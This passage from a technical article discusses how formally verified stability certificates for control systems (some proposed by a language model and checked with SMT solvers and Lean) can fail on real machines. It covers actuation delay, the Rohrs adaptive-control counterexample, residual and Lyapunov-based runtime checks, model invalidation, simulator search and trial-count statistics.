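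One example is a two-state system whose equations include a cosine. The model proposed the unit disc as the safe set. An SMT solver timed out while checking that motion on the disc's boundary always points inward, but Lean accepted the third attempt at a proof.

The method verified 81 of 105 systems, compared with 63 when the model had a single attempt without feedback. It verified 57 with only SMT solvers and 60 with only Lean. The table shows how the two kinds of checker performed on the 81 successful certificates, with times averaged over the systems each kind verified.

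| Checker | Polynomial systems (41) | Average time | Other systems (40) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT only | 41 | 1.7 s | 18 | 8.3 s |
| Lean only | 30 | 512 s | 34 | 638 s |
| Both | 41 | 2.5 s | 40 | 239 s |

The combined method's perfect score is automatic, because the comparison includes only certificates it had already verified. The solvers are fast when they succeed, so extra time rarely helps. They verified 58 certificates within 30 seconds per condition and only one more within 15 minutes.

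Most of the systems are small; only 25 of the 105 have five or more state variables. The method verified 66 of the 80 systems from published papers but only 8 of the 14 new ones. The new systems are mostly harder, but the language model may also have seen some of the published certificates during training.

All 105 problems give the system's equations, so these proofs don't cover errors in a learned model unless the engineer adds a bounded disturbance to each condition.

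## Testing a certificate against the real system

A certificate's proof does not show whether the real machine satisfies its premises. The model's error may even take a form that eps_A, eps_B and w-bar do not describe.

### One step of delay

Suppose the cart's commands now pass through a network and reach the motor one step late. The velocity then changes by the previous command instead of the current one. Write the gain as K = [-k1, -k2], and look for motions in which every quantity is multiplied by z at each step. They satisfy (z - 1)x1 = x2 and z(z - 1)x2 = u, and substituting the controller gives

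z(z - 1)² + k2(z - 1) + k1 = 0.

The loop is stable if all three roots have magnitude below 1.

| K | Largest root, no delay | Largest root, one step of delay | Product of gains around the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| [-0.04, -0.4] | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| [-0.25, -1] | 0.50 | 1.05 | 1.56 |
| [-1, -2] | 0 | 1.52 | 6.0 |

The gentle gain tolerated the least parameter error of the three, but it is the only one that survives the delay.

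With the usual gain, a cart that starts at rest at 0.5 is well inside the certified set. With the delay, the cart swings back and forth about every seven steps, and the swings grow until it passes the limit on the opposite side at step 34.

No A and B within the error bounds can reproduce this motion, because the delayed cart has a third state variable, the command not yet applied. An engineer who suspects a delay can still check stability with the small-gain theorem by treating the difference between the previous and current commands as the error. At each frequency, the size of this difference is |1/z - 1| times that of the command, reaching twice the command when the command changes sign at every step. The last column of the table gives the largest product of gains around the loop. For the gentle gain, this product is below one, which proves stability. The other two gains fail the test,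 and their roots show that they are unstable.

The original experiment may not reveal a delay either. If the engineer held each random force constant for 50 steps, only one record in fifty would show the delay. Applying a new random force at every step would make the delay hard to miss, because the least-squares fit would find almost no immediate response to the motor.

### The Rohrs counterexample

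Adaptive controllers, which adjust their own gains during operation, had the same problem on a larger scale. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) recount in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* that an adjustment rule from 1958 could cause instability. Researchers therefore derived new rules from Lyapunov functions, and by the end of the 1970s had proofs of global stability.

The proofs assumed that the engineer knew the plant's relative degree, which is the number of poles of its transfer function minus the number of zeros. The equivalent assumption in discrete time is that the delay is a known whole number of steps. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) still lists a known delay among the assumptions of the "ideal case".

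Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, broke this assumption with a mild change. Their controller was designed for a first-order plant, 2/(s + 1), but the simulated plant also contained the factor 229/(s² + 30s + 229). This factor is heavily damped and responds about 15 times faster than the part in the model. With the gains frozen at their starting values, the loop is stable. With adaptation on, they found the following:

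| Reference signal | Disturbance on the measured output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable within 20 time units |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability in 20 time units |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable within 72 |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Unstable within 560 |
| 0 | Constant, 3 | Unstable within 1,120 |

At 16.1 radians per unit of time, the loop's lag reaches 180 degrees, so the corrections reinforce the error. The slower failures instead come from growth in the feedback gain, which the adaptation rule changes in proportion to the measured output times the tracking error. A sine-wave disturbance on the measurement appears in both, so their product includes the square of the disturbance, which has a positive average, and the gain keeps growing. A large gain is harmless on the first-order model, but any constant gain above about 17 is unstable on the simulated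 plant. Halving the disturbance that remains in the output makes the drift take four times as long but does not stop it.

In an earlier report with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that such algorithms could not be used in practice because the physical system would eventually become unstable. In the 1985 version, they limited their criticism to the algorithms as published. They accepted that sufficiently varied inputs might fix some of the problems, but warned that the algorithms might tolerate only extremely small modelling errors. Until someone solved the problem, they recommended using these algorithms only where "safety nets", such as a known stable backup controller, could guarantee stability.

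Karl Johan Åström replied in a commentary printed after the paper. He attributed the trouble to adjusting two gains with a constant reference, which provides enough information to determine only one. The gains can then drift along a curve of equally good values until they reach a pair that makes the system unstable. A strong enough low-frequency reference determines both. If the engineer can't choose the reference, the controller can monitor how informative its signals are and, when they aren't informative enough, add small probing signals or stop adapting.

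Other researchers changed the adaptation rule. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) use projection, which keeps the gain within a chosen limit. They prove that all signals stay bounded for any bounded reference and for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes the Rohrs example. The loop must be stable with the gain held at its limit, so choosing the limit requires some knowledge of the unmodelled dynamics. Their equations also omit output disturbances, although disturbances caused the slow drift.

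*Classical Discrete-Time Adaptive Control Revisited* (2017) proves a bound in which the effect of each disturbance decays geometrically, as in a stable linear loop. The small-gain theorem then shows that the loop tolerates some unmodelled dynamics. If a disturbance from j steps ago contributes at most cλ^j times its size to the current state, and the unmodelled dynamics add a disturbance of at most μ times the largest past state, the state stays bounded when cμ/(1 - λ) is below one.

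The permitted mismatch can shrink as the model becomes more complex. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability as long as the unmodelled term stays below a threshold. A larger neural network may reduce that term, but it can also have larger Lipschitz constants, which lower the threshold.

These replies show that the counterexample does not rule out adaptive control in general. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, still considers practitioners' distrust warranted because several adaptive methods had flaws that were not obvious at first. The thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* describes practically meaningful stability margins as a long-standing open problem and proposes a solution for linear plants whose whole state is measured.

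### Comparing each step with the claimed bound

The most direct test during operation is to compute the residual x+ - A-hat x - B-hat u after each step and compare its length with

0.02|x| + 0.02|u| + 0.01.

When the delayed cart starts from rest at 0.5, its first residual is 0.125, which exceeds the bound of 0.0225, so the alarm comes 33 steps before the cart passes the limit. The alarm can trigger a switch to a backup controller, but the backup must also tolerate the delay. The gentle gain would be stable with the delay, unlike the usual one.

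The proof of the cart's state bound uses only this inequality, applied at every step. So a cart that starts in the certified set and follows u = Kx can't leave the set unless some residual exceeds the bound, whether the cause is a delay, a nonlinearity or a worn bearing. But the first residual to exceed the bound may occur on the step that takes the cart out of the set, so the alarm can come too late. Even if all past residuals were within the bound, the next one may not be.

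A residual above the bound means that some premise was false at that step, but it doesn't identify which one. If w-bar came from Gaussian noise, the noise alone will occasionally exceed it. Sensor errors also affect the residual. When each measured state can be off by 0.005, the residual can be off by 0.013, so the engineer has to raise the threshold by 0.013 to avoid false alarms from sensor error.

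Near the centre, the effect of the delay falls within the 0.01 allowance for disturbances. If nothing else disturbs the cart, the residuals exceed this allowance only once the position swings by about 0.02, about 80 steps before the swings reach the limit. A pattern in the smaller residuals can reveal the delay earlier. Under a delay, each residual equals the previous command minus the current one, whereas independent noise is unrelated to past commands.

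### Watching the Lyapunov function

The certificate also limits how the P-norm can change from one step to the next:

next P-norm ≤ 0.957 × current P-norm + 0.025.

A rise is not necessarily a violation, because disturbances can raise the P-norm when it is below 0.575.

If the controller applies u = Kx, this test is weaker than the residual test. On the delayed cart's first step, the P-norm stays at 0.887 when it should have fallen to at most 0.874, a difference that sensor noise could hide. At that state, the test would miss a sudden outward push of 0.11 on the velocity, even though the push is five times the residual bound.

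But this test can detect faults in the controller that the residuals miss. Suppose a software update drops the velocity term, so the command becomes u = -0.25 x1. The motor executes this command correctly, so every residual is zero. The loop is unstable, however. Its state grows by about 12% per step on average, so the P-norm will eventually rise more than the certificate allows.

A P-norm that stays within its allowance shows only that the state behaved well along the path it took. For an adaptive controller, the operator may not be able to compute the Lyapunov function, because that function usually includes the distance between the current gains and their unknown ideal values. In the Rohrs simulations, the output appeared to settle while the gain drifted.

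### Asking whether any permitted model fits the data

The residual test allows a different error at every step. Model invalidation asks whether a single model in the error set, with disturbances within their bound, could have produced the whole record. *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) uses this question to detect faults. For the cart, the engineer looks for D_A and D_B, each of size at most 0.02, such that

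|x+ - (A-hat + D_A)x - (B-hat + D_B)u| ≤ 0.01

for every record. This is a convex problem, so a solver can either find such a pair or prove that none exists.

Suppose the track is slightly tilted and always pushes the cart to the right with a force of 0.025. With the motor off and the cart at rest at 0.8, the residual is 0.025 and the bound is 0.026, so the residual test passes. It also passes at -0.8. But the first record requires a D_A that pushes the cart away from the center, and the second requires one that pushes it toward the center. No constant D_A can do both, so the two records together rule out the whole set.

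This failure does not by itself invalidate the cart's certificate, because a common P also covers errors that change over time. It would invalidate a certificate that uses parameter-dependent Lyapunov functions and assumes constant parameters. However, the tilt violates the cart certificate's premise closer to the centre, where the bound falls below 0.025.

Each noisy measurement appears in two records, as the result of one step and the start of the next, and its error must be the same in both. Suppose a quantity is constant in the model, the sensor error is at most 0.1, and the readings are 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Two sensor errors can explain each change, but no constant is within 0.1 of all three readings. *Robust Data-Driven Output-Feedback Reference Governor with Quantified Model Uncertainty* (2026) therefore treats the set of models obtained by bounding each residual separately as an outer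 approximation. Before trusting a model from that set, the engineer has to find a witness, a specific sequence of errors and disturbances that reproduces the data.

*Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) uses earlier data to build an approximate description of a system whose equations are unknown. Its test can invalidate a model but not validate one. *Probabilistic and Set-based Model Invalidation and Estimation using LMIs* (2013) gives a yes-or-no answer and also bounds the probability that the model satisfies the constraints imposed by the data.

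A successful fit is weak evidence if the data contain little movement. For example, a delayed cart resting at the centre fits the original model perfectly. The same problem affects unfalsified adaptive control, which discards candidate controllers that the data rule out and chooses among the rest. Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon, in *Unfalsified Adaptive Control*, warn that this method can connect a controller that destabilises the loop.

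### Searching for failures in a simulator

A detailed simulator can include effects the certificate leaves out, such as delays, motor limits and sensor lag. The engineer searches over starting states, disturbances and these added effects for a run that violates the limits.

If a simulated run violates the certificate while satisfying all of its premises, then the proof, the computed P or the simulator contains a mistake. If the run included an effect beyond those premises, the violation shows that the certificate doesn't cover that effect, and the engineer has to measure whether the real machine has it.

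Random disturbances are a poor way to search for the worst case. If each disturbance is a random point in the disc of radius 0.01, the learned cart's position has a standard deviation of 0.012. The worst case of 0.060 is nearly five standard deviations away, so a random search would almost never find it. An optimiser can instead choose each disturbance to push the cart further out. Short runs can also miss a failure. Without other disturbances, the delayed cart that started at rest at 0.5 is still within 0.85 of the centre after 30 steps, so a 30-step simulation would not show that it fails.

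If the search finds nothing, effects missing from the simulator may still cause failures, as they did with Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot.

### Counting clean trials

Some controllers have no error bound to check. Schoellig and colleagues list no intrinsic guarantees for model-free reinforcement learning, which trains a controller without modelling the dynamics. For such controllers, much of the evidence may be the number of trials run without a failure.

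If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in N trials is (1 - p)^N. Ruling out a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence requires this chance to be at most 5%, which takes about 3/p trials with no failures.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
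| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A single failure raises the number of trials required from 299 to 473. If Jäger and colleagues' 70 interventions with the longest prediction were independent, they would rule out only failure rates above about 4%. Their three test-track runs without a failure would rule out only rates above 63%.

The trials must also represent the conditions of use. A run of a thousand steps is one trial, not a thousand, because each state depends on the one before. Simulations chosen by an optimiser don't count, since they are not random samples of normal operation. If the software or the machine changes, the count must start again. Each trial must also last as long as the intended use. In the Rohrs example, the gain drifts until the loop becomes unstable, so any number of trials that ended before then would have shown no failure.

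### What a reviewer should ask for

| Premise | Evidence to ask for | Sign that it is broken |
|---|---|---|
| The model includes every important state and delay | Response tests with fast-changing inputs, and timing logs from command to motor | Residuals follow earlier commands |
| eps_A and eps_B are large enough | The experiment's inputs, and fresh data recorded under the certified controller | No single permitted model fits the record |
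| The disturbance stays within w-bar | A physical limit, or the noise distribution and the length of the run | Residuals above 0.01 when the cart is nearly at rest at the centre and the command is close to zero |
| The controller applies u = Kx | Software tests and motor limits | Logged commands differ from Kx, or the P-norm rises too much while the residuals stay small |
| The measured state is accurate | Sensor calibration and a bound on the measurement error | The change in position does not match the measured velocity |
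| The run starts in the certified set | The starting state and its P-norm | The starting P-norm is above 1.272 |
| The machine has not changed since the experiment | Maintenance records and recent residuals | Residuals grow over weeks or after a repair |
| The proof and computation are correct | An independent check of P and of each inequality | A simulation that satisfies every premise breaks the limit |
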